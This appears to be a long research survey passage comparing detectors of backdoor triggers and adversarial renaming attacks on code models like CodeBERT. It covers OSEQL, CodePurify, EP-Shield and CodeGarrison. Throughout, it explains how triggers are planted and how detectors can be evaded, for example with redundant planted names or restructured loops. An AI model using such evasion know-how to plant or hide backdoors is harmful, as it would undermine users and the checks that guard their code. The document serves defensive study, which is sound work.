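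For code, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, developed OSEQL, which removes one line at a time. Their test programs averaged 55 lines for defect detection and 68 for clone detection, so checking one takes roughly 56 or 69 forward passes. OSEQL collects the model's output scores for all the shortened copies and looks for an outlier among them. One of its three outlier tests uses the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. A score counts as an outlier if it lies outside the range

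$$\big[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)\,\big]$$

OSEQL then discards every outlier whose removal leaves the model's answer unchanged. If several remain, it reports the line whose removal changed the score most. A person then checks whether that line is dead code.

In one example, the line `int capacity = 5333;` makes a backdoored CodeBERT classify a flawed function from QEMU as safe. The normal range of scores for that function is only 0.000075 to 0.001475, and only removing the planted line produces a score outside it. When a model is this confident, the range is so narrow that even a tiny change counts as an outlier, so the method relies largely on the requirement that the answer must change to tell planted code from harmless code.

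In the full test on CodeBERT, the quartile version of OSEQL detected 441 of 442 functions with a trigger, but it also flagged 266 of 448 clean functions, or 59%. For clone detection, it detected all 500 triggered inputs but also flagged 434 of 500 clean ones. Across the models and outlier tests, the false positive rate averaged 55% for defect detection and 75% for clone detection, so a reviewer would have to inspect more than half of the clean code.

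Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, look at how the changes are distributed over the whole program. Their method masks each identifier and each statement in turn and takes the absolute change in the model's confidence, Iᵢ, as the score. They expect one large change when the code contains a trigger and many moderate changes when it is clean. They measure this with entropy, which is highest when all the values are equal:

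$$P_i = \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

If H falls below a threshold, the detector treats the program as poisoned and takes the part with the highest score as the trigger. Mu and colleagues use clean programs to set the threshold, based on how many of those programs they are willing to alter by mistake. If no clean programs are available, they recommend a threshold of 0.1.

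The formula as printed can't produce such a low value. The four scores in the invented example give an entropy of 1.34, close to the 1.39 that four equal scores would give, even though `mp3` is clearly the part responsible. With confidences between 0 and 1, the entropy of any program with two or more parts is at least 0.58. The working software presumably rescales the scores first. Entropy also rises with the number of parts, so a fixed threshold may classify long programs as clean just because of their length.

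The entropy rule may also fail to transfer from triggers to adversarial inputs because many attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, which leaves the program close to the point where the model would switch back. Near that point, ordinary parts of the input matter too. In the altered film review from Mosca and colleagues, masking the harmless word "absolutely" cut the lead of the wrong answer from 4.02 to 0.79. In the original review, masking the same word lowered the lead only from 6.89 to 6.86. If adversarial code behaves this way, its scores will be spread out, and the entropy rule would classify it as clean.

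### Why every occurrence of a name has to go

Han and colleagues note that renaming changes every occurrence of an identifier, so in the function above `mp3` appears in both the parameter list and the loop. If a detector masks only the occurrence in the loop, the model's input still contains the other one, and its answer may hardly change. The planted name would then get a low score and look harmless.

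The same difficulty affects OSEQL on renamed code. The two occurrences of `mp3` are on different lines, so every copy with one line missing still contains the name. Mu and colleagues tested OSEQL against backdoor triggers that rename an identifier, using CodeBERT and CodeT5 on defect and clone detection. The attacks still succeeded between 88.61% and 99.47% of the time. With CodePurify, which masks all occurrences of an identifier together, they succeeded between 1.51% and 57.69% of the time. When CodePurify masked only statements, it was almost useless against renaming.

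Dead code can cause a similar problem if it spans several lines, since removing one line leaves the others. Mu and colleagues therefore mask a whole statement, such as an `if` together with its body.

Deleting tokens is also a problem because code has a stricter grammar than English. A film review is still readable without the word "screen", but if a detector deletes `mp3` from `while (i <= mp3)`, the comparison has no right-hand side and the function no longer compiles. The model's output may then change because the syntax is broken, and the detector can't distinguish this from the effect of removing a deceptive name.

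In the C programs, 39% of OSEQL's false positives pointed to a line that contained only a curly brace, usually a closing one. Hussain and colleagues added a step that ignores these lines. For CodeBERT with the quartile test, this reduced the false positives among the 448 clean functions from 266 to 122 (27% of the functions), and the method missed no more triggers than before.

Mu and colleagues also tried ONION on program repair, where the model receives faulty code and writes a corrected version. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference. ONION lowered CodeBERT's average score on clean inputs from 83.29 to 47.76. A repair model copies most of its input, so the tokens that ONION deletes are probably missing from the output too.

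Masking disrupts the code less than deletion because it keeps a placeholder where the name was. CodePurify replaces each token in a name with one mask token. For example, CodeBERT splits `updated_size` into three tokens, so three masks replace it at every occurrence. When CodePurify masks a statement, it keeps keywords such as `return` to preserve some of the structure.

### How much of the evidence concerns adversarial code

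| Method | Tested on | Victim model | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Triggers in English text | BERT | 75.66% of trigger words | 28.8% of clean sentences lost a word |
| WDR | Adversarial English text | DistilBERT | 95.2% | 10.5% |
| Outlier rule of Yefet and colleagues | Adversarial Java code | code2vec | No figure | No figure |
| OSEQL, ignoring braces | Dead-code triggers in C | CodeBERT | 99.8% | 27.2% |
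| OSEQL | Dead-code triggers in Java | CodeBERT | 100% | 86.8% |
| CodePurify | Triggers in C and Java | CodeBERT, CodeT5 | No figure | No figure |

None of the three methods that measure the victim model's reaction has been tested on adversarial code. WDR comes from work on adversarial text, and OSEQL and CodePurify come from work on backdoor triggers, so the evidence for using them against adversarial code is indirect. The outlier rule is the only method in the table whose developers tested it on adversarial code, and it compares names without running the victim model.

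The results on triggers probably make the task look easier than it is, because a backdoored model depends heavily on its trigger, while an adversarial name may have had just enough influence to change the model's answer. The results on English text are more comparable in this respect, but a replaced word usually occurs once, while a renamed variable may occur dozens of times.

CodePurify's results are also hard to convert into detection rates, because Mu and colleagues report how often the attack still succeeds after the tool has rewritten the code. In their defect detection test, the poisoned functions are all defective, and the attack succeeds if the model labels them "not defective". CodePurify reduced the attack success rate from 99.92% to 44.24% for CodeBERT. Some of the remaining successes may be defects that CodeBERT would have missed without the attack, since its accuracy on clean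 code was about 62%.

For CodeT5, the attack success rate fell to 4.32%, so the model recognised nearly all the flaws after the rewrite. Yet its accuracy on clean functions was only about 60%. This may be because the rewriting itself pushes CodeT5 towards answering "defective", which would lower the measured attack success rate whether or not CodePurify had found the trigger.

### Where leave-one-out scores fail

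An attacker may plant two names that are each enough to mislead the model. Suppose the attacker also renames `buf` to `CPUArchState` in the invented function, and the probability of "not defective" rises to 0.92. Masking `mp3` lowers it only to 0.88, and masking `CPUArchState` only to 0.87, because the remaining name still misleads the model. The two names therefore score 0.04 and 0.05, no higher than harmless names, and only masking both at once would reveal the attack.

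A detector could test every pair of identifiers, but the number of forward passes grows quickly. A function with 20 identifiers has 190 pairs, so testing all single names and all pairs takes 211 forward passes instead of 21. An attack with three such names would still go undetected. The outlier rule of Yefet and colleagues has a related weakness, since it replaces at most one name per program and leaves any second planted name in place.

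This kind of redundancy may be uncommon in attacks that change one name at a time and stop once the model's answer becomes wrong. Undoing the last change would restore the correct answer, and masking that name will often do the same. Attacks that alter several names together may not depend on any single name. Mosca and colleagues warned that detectors like theirs could lead to attacks that don't rely on a few words.

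Leave-one-out scoring can raise false alarms because it measures how much the model's answer depends on a name, and the answer can depend heavily on one name in a clean program too. If a model correctly recognises a flaw mainly because a variable is named `unchecked_length`, masking that variable may change the answer just as masking `mp3` did.

OSEQL's results suggest that this is common. It flags a program only if removing a single line reverses the answer, and that happened for more than half of the clean programs. Lines with lone braces explain only some of these cases. The problem is probably worse with weak models. CodeBERT's accuracy in defect detection is not far above chance, so many of its answers may be close calls that any small change can reverse.

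Short inputs are especially prone to false alarms. On a dataset of brief film reviews, the WDR detector still caught 85.1% of adversarial texts, but its overall score, the average of its F1 on adversarial and on clean texts, fell from 92.1 to 74.1. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 36% of clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain only a few words that matter, which makes an unaltered word look like an adversarial replacement. A function of five or six lines could cause the same problem.

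Leave-one-out detection is also less reliable when an attack changes the program's structure in many places. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop doesn't add a separate part that a detector can remove. If the attacker rewrites six statements and each rewrite shifts the output slightly, masking one leaves the other five in place. CodePurify has a particular weakness here because it keeps keywords when it masks a statement, so `while` remains visible in every masked copy.

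Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, studied triggers of this type, such as replacing `i++` with `i+=1`. Detection rates for the automated defences they tried averaged more than 25% lower for these triggers than for inserted code or altered names. They compared backdoor detection in general, so their result is only indirect evidence about leave-one-out scores. But attacks such as HogVul and Strike already combine restructuring with renaming, and masking the new names one at a time would leave the restructured code untouched.

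## Can a distilled or trained detector do the job in one pass?

A leave-one-out detector needs many forward passes because it reruns the model with a different part of the program left out each time. A trained detector is fitted in advance on thousands of examples, and can then give each new program a suspicion score in one pass. It also scores the program as a whole, so it might catch attacks that leave-one-out scores miss, such as two planted names that are each enough to mislead the victim model.

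Some trained detectors use knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Others learn directly from labelled examples.

### Four uses of distillation

Research on adversarial inputs uses distillation for four purposes, and only two of them produce a detector:

- The student can copy a slow detector. It learns to predict the detector's scores and then takes its place.
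- The student can serve as a comparison. It learns to imitate the teacher on clean inputs only, both models stay in use, and a large difference between their outputs raises the alarm.
- Defensive distillation changes the victim model. Researchers proposed it for image classifiers in 2016. They trained a second classifier on the output probabilities of the first, so that small changes to an image would affect its answer less. It doesn't inspect inputs, and later attacks defeated it.
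- Compression replaces the victim model with a smaller copy that runs faster. It isn't a defence, and it can make the model easier to mislead.

To copy a slow detector, engineers choose the student's weights φ so that its score g(x) comes close to the detector's score s(x):

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(g_{\phi}(x)-s(x))^2\big]$$

The training programs have to include adversarial ones, or the student won't learn to predict high scores. For example, running a leave-one-out detector on 10,000 programs with 20 identifiers each takes 210,000 forward passes, but only once. A student trained on the resulting scores could then estimate a new program's largest leave-one-out score in a single pass. It would have to learn which names influence one particular victim model, so it might need retraining whenever that model changed. None of the leave-one-out detectors described above includes such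 a student.

For a comparison detector, the student S learns to match the teacher's internal features T(x), the numbers that the teacher computes on the way to its answer:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\,\in\,\text{clean}}\big[\lVert S_{\phi}(x)-T(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

The two formulas look alike, but a mismatch on an adversarial input is an error when the student is supposed to copy a detector and the detection signal when the student serves as a comparison.

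### Copying GPT-4's judgement of names

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, distilled a detector for code called EP-Shield from GPT-4. A different team developed CodePurify. EP-Shield is trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgments of how natural the names in a program are. Neither model uses the victim model's answer.

To collect training data, Mu and colleagues ran four renaming attacks on three small models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) in clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. Besides MHM and ALERT, they used Beam-Attack, which keeps several promising sets of new names as it searches, and WIR-Random, which replaces the most influential names with random ones. They kept only the successful attacks, which gave them more than 50,000 adversarial programs.

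GPT-4 then rated each program from 1 to 5, following instructions to judge how well each new name fitted its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. In one example, an attack had changed `swapBlank` to `swapBlace` and the method name `copy` to `create`. GPT-4 gave the program a 2 because "Blace" means nothing and `create` doesn't suit a method that makes a copy.

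The student is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It learned to write both GPT-4's short analysis, a, and its score, s:

$$\min_{\phi}\ -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\phi}(a, s \mid c_o, c_a)\big]$$

Here c_o is the original code, c_a is the altered code, and P is the probability that the student assigns to GPT-4's exact text. Training used half of the 50,000 examples, and testing used the other half.

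The main reason to replace GPT-4 is cost. A detector that guards a model must check every query, including those an attacker sends while searching for an adversarial input that works. Mu and colleagues estimate that checking one ALERT attack on clone detection with GPT-4 would cost about $18, since the attack sends more than 2,000 queries of about 300 tokens each. A local model also keeps private code in-house.

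EP-Shield needs only one call per program, but its model has about 56 times as many parameters as CodeBERT. Reading a program once therefore takes more computation than the 21 CodeBERT passes that a leave-one-out check needs for 20 identifiers, and writing the analysis adds another pass for every token it generates. This distilled detector is slower than masking the names one at a time if the victim model is as small as CodeBERT, and it saves time only if the victim model is large.

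### How well the student agrees with GPT-4 and with people

Six programmers with at least three years' experience also scored the test programs. The table shows how often two judges gave exactly the same score:

| Task | Student and GPT-4 | Student and people | GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| Vulnerability detection | 85% | 84% | 87% |
| Code summarisation | 60% | 67% | 63% |

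The student agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does. Any two judges gave scores within one point of each other at least 92% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the programs received very low scores. On code from the MHM attack, the student gave the same score as GPT-4 in 85% of cases. But GPT-4 gave that code a 1 in about 87% of cases, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, so a judge that always answered 1 would have done about as well. On code from ALERT, which uses more plausible names, the student matched GPT-4 in 45% of cases, and always answering 2 would have matched it in about 44%.

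Correlation is a better test because a model that gives every program the same score gets no credit. The student's scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the human scores, while the best of seven older measures reached 0.44. Perplexity, the basis of ONION's scores, had almost no correlation with human judgement (−0.03). ONION uses changes in perplexity, not the perplexity of a whole program, but the result still suggests that perplexity is a poor guide to what programmers find odd.

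### Why GPT-4's scores are not detection rates

To use EP-Shield as a detector, engineers flag every program whose score is at or below a threshold. Mu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2, because GPT-4 gave most adversarial programs a 1 or a 2. For attacks on CodeBERT, the shares were:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 99.58% | 99.93% | 98.65% |
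| WIR-Random | 99.11% | 98.82% | 98.26% |
| ALERT | 92.04% | 95.95% | 76.09% |
| Beam-Attack | 85.88% | 85.94% | 57.30% |

GPT-4 saw the original program when it chose the scores, and it was told that the second program was adversarial. A real detector receives only one program and has to determine whether it is adversarial, so these results are not detection rates.

In one of the paper's examples, an attack changes the Java function `float4(int a, int b, int c, int d)` to `f256(int a, int b, int c, int j)`. Both changes are obvious next to the original. A reader who saw only the changed version might wonder why `j` follows `c`, but programmers also write stranger things with no intent to deceive.

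Mu and colleagues recognise that a deployed detector receives only one program, and they change the student's instructions to match, but they don't report a detection rate for that setting. The student may also be poorly prepared for it, because every program it learned to score was a successful adversarial input. Clean code appeared in its training only as the original for comparison. EP-Shield can also rewrite suspect names, and its published success rates of about 90% to 99% are for that repair step, which starts from programs already known to be adversarial.

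The false positive rates are more direct evidence. Mu and colleagues had the student score 1,000 clean programs from each task:

| Scores that raise a flag | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Code summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44% | 0.58% | 2.23% |
| 1 or 2 | 6.07% | 3.91% | 9.47% |
| 1 to 3 | 15.44% | 7.29% | 16.76% |
| 1 to 4 | 64.30% | 62.27% | 60.52% |

The jump in the last row means that roughly half of clean programs score exactly 4, so a threshold of 4 is useless. At the suggested threshold of 2, the detector would flag 3.9% to 9.5% of clean programs. This is far fewer than OSEQL's 27% to 87%, although those tests used other data and backdoor triggers.

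A threshold of 1 would reduce false alarms to a level that might be acceptable in a busy repository, but it would probably miss many of the more careful attacks. Even with the original code for comparison, GPT-4 gave a 1 to only 31–66% of ALERT's programs against CodeBERT, depending on the task. For MHM, the range was 80–97%.

EP-Shield also judges nothing but names. Dead code with ordinary names, or a restructured loop, gives it little to object to.

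### Students that know only clean inputs

A detector that compares a student model with its teacher doesn't need examples of attacks, so in principle it could detect new ones. The clearest test is a master's thesis on image recognition, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), which adapts a method that factories use to find defective products by training a model on flawless ones.

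The teacher is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with the same weights as the victim model. Ten much smaller student networks learn to reproduce its features on clean images. There are two reasons to expect them to fail on an adversarial image:

- The attack searches for pixel changes that push the teacher's features somewhere unusual. The students have only learned to match the teacher on ordinary images, so nothing in their training tells them what the teacher computes there.
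- The students have a different design from the teacher. Changes that exploit the teacher's particular weights are therefore less likely to move the students' outputs in the same way.

Rojas warns that a student with the same architecture as the teacher might learn to copy it even on adversarial images. The two would then agree when they should differ, making the student useless for detection.

The suspicion score combines two quantities. The error e measures how far the M students are from the teacher on average, and the variance v measures how far they are from one another:

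$$e=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert S_m(x)-T(x)\rVert^2,\qquad v=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert S_m(x)-\bar{S}(x)\rVert^2$$

$$A(x)=\frac{e-\mu_e}{\sigma_e}+\frac{v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

S̄ is the students' average output, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity on clean images, so a typical clean image scores close to 0. The variance helps because training doesn't make students with different random starting weights give the same output on an input unlike any they were trained on.

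Rojas measured detection by the area under the curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.2 on this scale and random guessing scores 0.02. The results below are for a strong attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. The last column shows an older detector, which measures how far the victim model's features are from their usual values on clean images:

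| Images | Victim's accuracy under attack | Student ensemble | Older detector (Mahalanobis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.14% | 0.2000 | 0.1999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.37% | 0.1849 | 0.1566 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.35% | 0.0874 | 0.1671 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0% | 0.0231 | 0.1542 |

The students did extremely well on digits, but the attack hardly ever misled the victim model there. On ImageNet, where the attack always succeeded, they were barely better than chance and didn't catch most attacks until the pixel changes were eight times as large.

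Rojas suggests that small students have more trouble learning the teacher's behaviour when the images are more varied, and that larger students might close the gap. The older detector has an advantage because it used attacked images to weight its layers. The student ensemble did not train on attacked images, although Rojas used them to choose which version of the students to keep.

Code is probably closer to ImageNet than to handwritten digits. Programmers keep inventing names, so clean programs would often contain tokens unfamiliar to the students, which might then disagree with the teacher on those programs too. But replacing a name is a larger change than slightly altering a pixel, so attacks on code could be easier to detect. The thesis used only images, so its results can't show how well the detector would work on code.

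### Disagreement inside the victim model

*CodeImprove* (Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang, 2025) looks for disagreement within a single code model in order to find and rewrite "out-of-scope" inputs, which are programs the model is likely to get wrong.

A model such as CodeBERT processes code in a series of layers. Rathnasuriya and colleagues attach a small classifier to each layer and train it on the same task as the model, leaving the model's own layers unchanged. Each classifier gives its own answer based on what the model has computed up to that layer. If the answers from early and late layers all match the final answer, the model can probably handle the program.

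With y* for the victim model's answer and p with the subscript k for the probabilities from sub-model k, the validity score at that layer is

$$V_k=\begin{cases}p_k(y^*)+\big[p_k(y^*)-p_k(y_2)\big] & \text{if sub-model } k \text{ also prefers } y^*\\[4pt] p_k(y^*)-\big[p_k(y_1)-p_k(y^*)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where y₁ is the sub-model's preferred answer and y₂ its second choice. Suppose the victim model answers "not defective". A sub-model that gives this answer a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while one that gives it only 0.3 contributes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A weighted average over the layers gives the final score, and the detector flags programs below a threshold of 0.3 for vulnerability detection or 0.2 for defect prediction.

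The sub-models share the victim model's layers, so in principle one forward pass computes everything except the outputs of the small added classifiers. Training a sub-model took 15 to 21 minutes on an older graphics card. Like adversarial training, the method requires access to the model's internals.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues tested it on Devign, which has two labels, and on programs from the competition site CodeChef, each labeled with one of four outcomes, such as "wrong output". RoBERTa is a model trained first on English text and then on each task.

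| Dataset | Victim model | AUC | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.876 | 70.4% | 13.7% |
| Devign | RoBERTa | 0.825 | 60.4% | 14.7% |
| Devign | GraphCodeBERT | 0.781 | 47.2% | 13.0% |
| CodeChef | CodeBERT | 0.911 | 57.9% | 3.0% |
| CodeChef | RoBERTa | 0.924 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| CodeChef | GraphCodeBERT | 0.909 | 56.1% | 3.3% |

Ten standard measures of uncertainty did much worse on the same programs. CodeBERT's confidence in its own answers had an AUC of only 0.552 on Devign, and no standard measure exceeded 0.624 on either dataset. Any defence that simply rejects low-confidence answers may therefore work poorly.

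However, these scores measure how well the detector separated ordinary test programs that the model got wrong from those it got right, not how well it detected adversarial inputs. The scores may carry over, since the model also gets adversarial inputs wrong. But attackers choose their edits to make the model confident in a wrong answer, and a misleading name enters at the first layer, so it reaches every sub-model. The sub-models might then all give the same wrong answer.

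The result for CodeBERT on Devign is also hard to explain. Devign has only two labels, so an engineer could reverse every flagged answer. Given the flagging rates in the table, that would raise CodeBERT's accuracy from 62.74% to about 80%, well above the 71.52% that CodeImprove achieved by rewriting the flagged programs. It would be surprising if CodeBERT's layers contained that much information that its final answer doesn't reflect. Part of the published formula depends on whether the victim model's answer is "correct", which a deployed detector can't know. Presumably this means only that the sub-model agrees with the answer, as in the version above, but if the software used the true labels, the AUC would be too high.

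### A classifier that learns from attacks

Engineers can also train a classifier on clean and adversarial code without a teacher model. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* does this with a detector called CodeGarrison. The paper calls its altered programs "poisoned", but they come from attacks on models that were already trained, so they are adversarial inputs in the sense used here.

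CodeGarrison first converts a Java program into embeddings with three existing models: code2vec, CodeBERT and FastText, a simple model that builds embeddings from short strings of characters. A neural network then uses the combined embeddings to label the program clean or altered. The detector doesn't query the victim model, so it could protect any model without access to that model's weights or confidence scores.

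The dataset has 125,000 clean programs and 125,000 altered ones, divided equally among four attacks. Two are MHM and ALERT. DAMP uses the victim model's gradients to choose new names or dead code. CodeFooler adapts an attack on English text that replaces words with near-synonyms. CodeGarrison's results for each attack were:

| Attack | Detection rate | Implied false positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy if training left this attack out |
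|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 92.8% | 6.6% | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| MHM | 97.4% | 6.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| ALERT | 96.8% | 6.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| CodeFooler | 91.2% | 10.7% | 90.3% | 60.9% |

The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision (the share of flags that are correct), assuming half of the test programs were clean. They are similar to EP-Shield's at its suggested threshold. CodeGarrison also reports measured detection rates for single programs.

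The last column is the most useful for judging how the detector would handle a new attack. Leaving out DAMP, MHM or ALERT made almost no difference, so whatever the detector learned from the other attacks was enough. Leaving out CodeFooler reduced it to a little better than guessing. It still flagged 77.0% of CodeFooler's programs, but the published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of clean ones. (The paper gives the accuracy as 68.6% in one place, but only 60.9% fits its reported average of 85.6%.)

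According to the paper, CodeFooler is hard to detect because its edits barely change the embeddings. That would explain missed attacks, but not why so many more clean programs were flagged. The clean programs in the CodeFooler test may have differed from the others, or the training may have been unstable. CodeFooler's names are often long or meaningless, so they look more suspicious to people than the other attacks' names. A tool that evaluates how natural code looks, such as EP-Shield, might therefore catch attacks that CodeGarrison misses.

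It is unclear how much more accurate CodeGarrison is than ONION. In the main results, ONION's accuracy is 89.3% to 91.1%, between 1 and 5 percentage points below CodeGarrison's. A summary in the same paper lists ONION's accuracy as 41.9% to 54.0%, about the level of guessing.

CodeBERT's embeddings alone gave an accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 95.0% for all three kinds of embeddings together. A single CodeBERT pass followed by a small classifier would therefore be only 2.5 percentage points less accurate. It would also need the least compute of the detectors in this section and come closest to a one-pass design.

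It is less certain what the classifier has learned to recognise. All of its clean programs were untouched and all of its altered ones had passed through an attack tool, so it may respond to signs of automatic renaming in general. If so, it might also flag code in which a programmer has renamed variables for legitimate reasons. A fairer test would include programs with random renamings that don't change the victim model's answer.

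### A compressed victim model is easier to mislead

Distillation can also make the attacker's job easier. Companies compress code models so that they run quickly on a programmer's laptop, and Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, tested what this does to their resistance. The distillation method, called Compressor, shrinks CodeBERT from 476 MB to about 3 MB. It searches for a suitable small architecture and then trains the student with this loss:

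$$L=-\frac{T^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{p_i}{T}\Big)\cdot\log\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{q_i}{T}\Big)$$

For each of the n training programs, p contains the teacher's logits and q contains the student's. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, so the student also learns the probabilities the teacher assigns to answers other than its top one.

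On clean code, the distilled model was as accurate as the full CodeBERT, with 96% in clone detection and 98% in vulnerability detection, but it was far weaker under attack. In clone detection, ALERT succeeded 97.1% of the time against the distilled model, 16.8% against a pruned version, in which the least important weights are set to zero, and 9.7% against a quantised version, which stores its weights less precisely. Mu and colleagues found that ALERT misled the full CodeBERT on 11.07% of inputs from the same filtered dataset.

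Awal and colleagues compared the distilled model with the original under four attacks on two tasks, and the distilled model was never more robust. The pruned models were more robust than their originals in 12% of 36 comparisons, and the quantised models in 22%. But the distilled model was also much smaller than the others, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

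*Leveraging Mixture of Experts (MoE) to Improve Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how a student can be accurate but fragile. A teacher and its student both classify a piece of code correctly, so they score the same on clean-code accuracy, but the teacher's confidence is 0.99 and the student's is 0.51. After an attacker renames `off` to `addr` and `sig` to `tag`, only the teacher still classifies the code correctly.

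The method in that paper, MoEKD, gives the student several teachers, each specialising in a group of security flaws, such as one category in a public catalogue. For each program in the training data, a separate model picks the two most relevant teachers and combines their logits, and the student learns from the result with the same loss as above. On a balanced version of BigVul, this raised the accuracy of a compressed CodeBERT from 54% to 61%, compared with 65% for the full model. It also improved robustness by up to 30% over students with one teacher.

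A distilled detector could have the same weakness as a distilled victim model. If it reproduces its teacher's scores on ordinary test programs but with little margin, small changes to the names in an adversarial program could push its score below the threshold. High agreement between student and teacher, such as Mu and colleagues report, doesn't rule this out.

Because compressed models are fragile, a company that uses a compressed CodeBERT could detect some attacks by also running the full model and flagging any program on which the two answers differ. Many names that mislead the compressed model would leave the full model's answer unchanged, as in the example above. In clone detection, both models are right 96% of the time on clean code, so they could disagree on at most about 8% of clean programs. But the company would have to run the full model on every input, so it might as well use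 that model's answer. Comparing the two would be more useful against attacks aimed at the full model, though neither study measured how often those attacks fail on the compressed model.

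## How much detection is lost when a detector is made faster?

No published study seems to have run a leave-one-out detector and a distilled one on the same adversarial code and reported both detection rates and running times. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing four detectors on the same code, but it shows running times only in charts. Any estimate of the detection lost to speed must therefore rely on how the detectors work and on experiments that replaced or skipped a slow step. In one of those experiments, the fastest version was also the most accurate.

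### Counting forward passes

A trained classifier about the size of CodeBERT needs one forward pass per program, and a leave-one-out detector needs *n* + 1. Han and colleagues counted an average of 6.55 identifiers per program in their defect-detection data and 8.20 in their clone-detection data, far fewer than the 20 used as an example earlier. The table converts these counts into estimated costs, with one CodeBERT pass as the unit:

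| Detector | Estimated cost per program |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier the size of CodeBERT | 1 |
| Leave-one-out by identifier, defect detection | 7.6 |
| Leave-one-out by identifier, clone detection | 9.2 |
| Leave-one-out by token, 300-token function | 301 |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, score only | 56 |
| The same judge, also writing a 100-token analysis | about 75 |

The estimates for the judge assume that computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters. They probably understate the delay, because the judge writes its analysis one token at a time.

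Masking by identifier takes less extra computation than it first appears, because its count includes the run that produces the victim model's answer, which is needed anyway. A separate classifier adds a pass to that run, so masking takes about 7.6 passes in total and the classifier takes 2. Masking more kinds of parts takes more passes. CodePurify, by Mu and colleagues, makes one copy for each identifier and another for each statement, so a function with 7 identifiers and 12 statements takes 20 passes, including the run on the original code.

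Han and colleagues' own defence can be used to check this way of counting, because it runs CodeBERT on 100 altered copies of each program. It took 0.724 seconds per program in defect detection and 1.535 seconds in clone detection. Adversarially trained models, which run once, took 0.010 to 0.016 seconds. Running the 100 copies took between 48 and 110 times as long as a single run, roughly as expected. At the defect-detection speed, masking every identifier in an average defect-detection program would take about 0.05 seconds, and masking every token in a 300-token function would take about 2.2 seconds.

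Forward passes account for only part of a detector's running time. Han and colleagues spent 1,328 seconds preparing the altered copies for 1,000 defect-detection programs, or about 1.3 seconds per program, which is longer than CodeBERT took to process them. Masking a name is simpler than their random spelling changes, but a leave-one-out detector still has to parse each program and build its copies before the model can run.

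Some detectors compare several transformed copies of an input. Processing all the copies at once can save time but takes more memory, according to *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which concerns images. The paper's own detector uses a single pass and takes 0.12 seconds per image. Some simpler detectors in the same comparison were faster but either used more memory or were less robust.

### When the fastest version detects the most

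*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* introduced KillBadCode, which removes examples with backdoor triggers from training data. Like ONION, it deletes one token at a time and measures whether the rest of the code becomes easier to predict, but it then adds up each token's effect over the whole dataset. It treats the ten tokens with the largest totals as likely triggers and discards every program that contains one of them.

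The scoring model can be very simple. KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, based on how often such sequences occurred in about 2,000 clean programs. Its developers also tried CodeBERT and CodeLlama as the scoring model, on defect-detection data with a fixed trigger added to some names:

| Scoring model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Total time | Time per function (calculated) |
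|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100% | 3.81% | 20 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| CodeBERT | 59.87% | 65.24% | 6 hours 33 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.87% | 21 hours 18 minutes | 3.5 seconds |

The times per function are correct only if each run covered all 21,854 training functions. CodeBERT's 1.1 seconds is within about a factor of two of the estimate above for masking single tokens, although the hardware probably differed.

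The larger models, CodeBERT and CodeLlama, were slower and less accurate than the 4-gram model. The developers attribute the lower accuracy to these models using the whole program to make each prediction, so one odd token makes little difference. The 4-gram model uses very little context, so an odd token affects it more. It gave the trigger `rb` an average score more than 12 times that of the next-highest token, while CodeBERT scored `rb` below several ordinary words.

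In 20 combinations of task and attack, KillBadCode detected every poisoned example. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.53% to 23.43% and averaged 6.8%, although the paper's abstract gives 8.30%, which doesn't match its detailed results. KillBadCode took 5 to 43 minutes per dataset, while ONION, using CodeLlama, took 17 to 43 hours. ONION's average detection rate was 25% to 43%, depending on the task.

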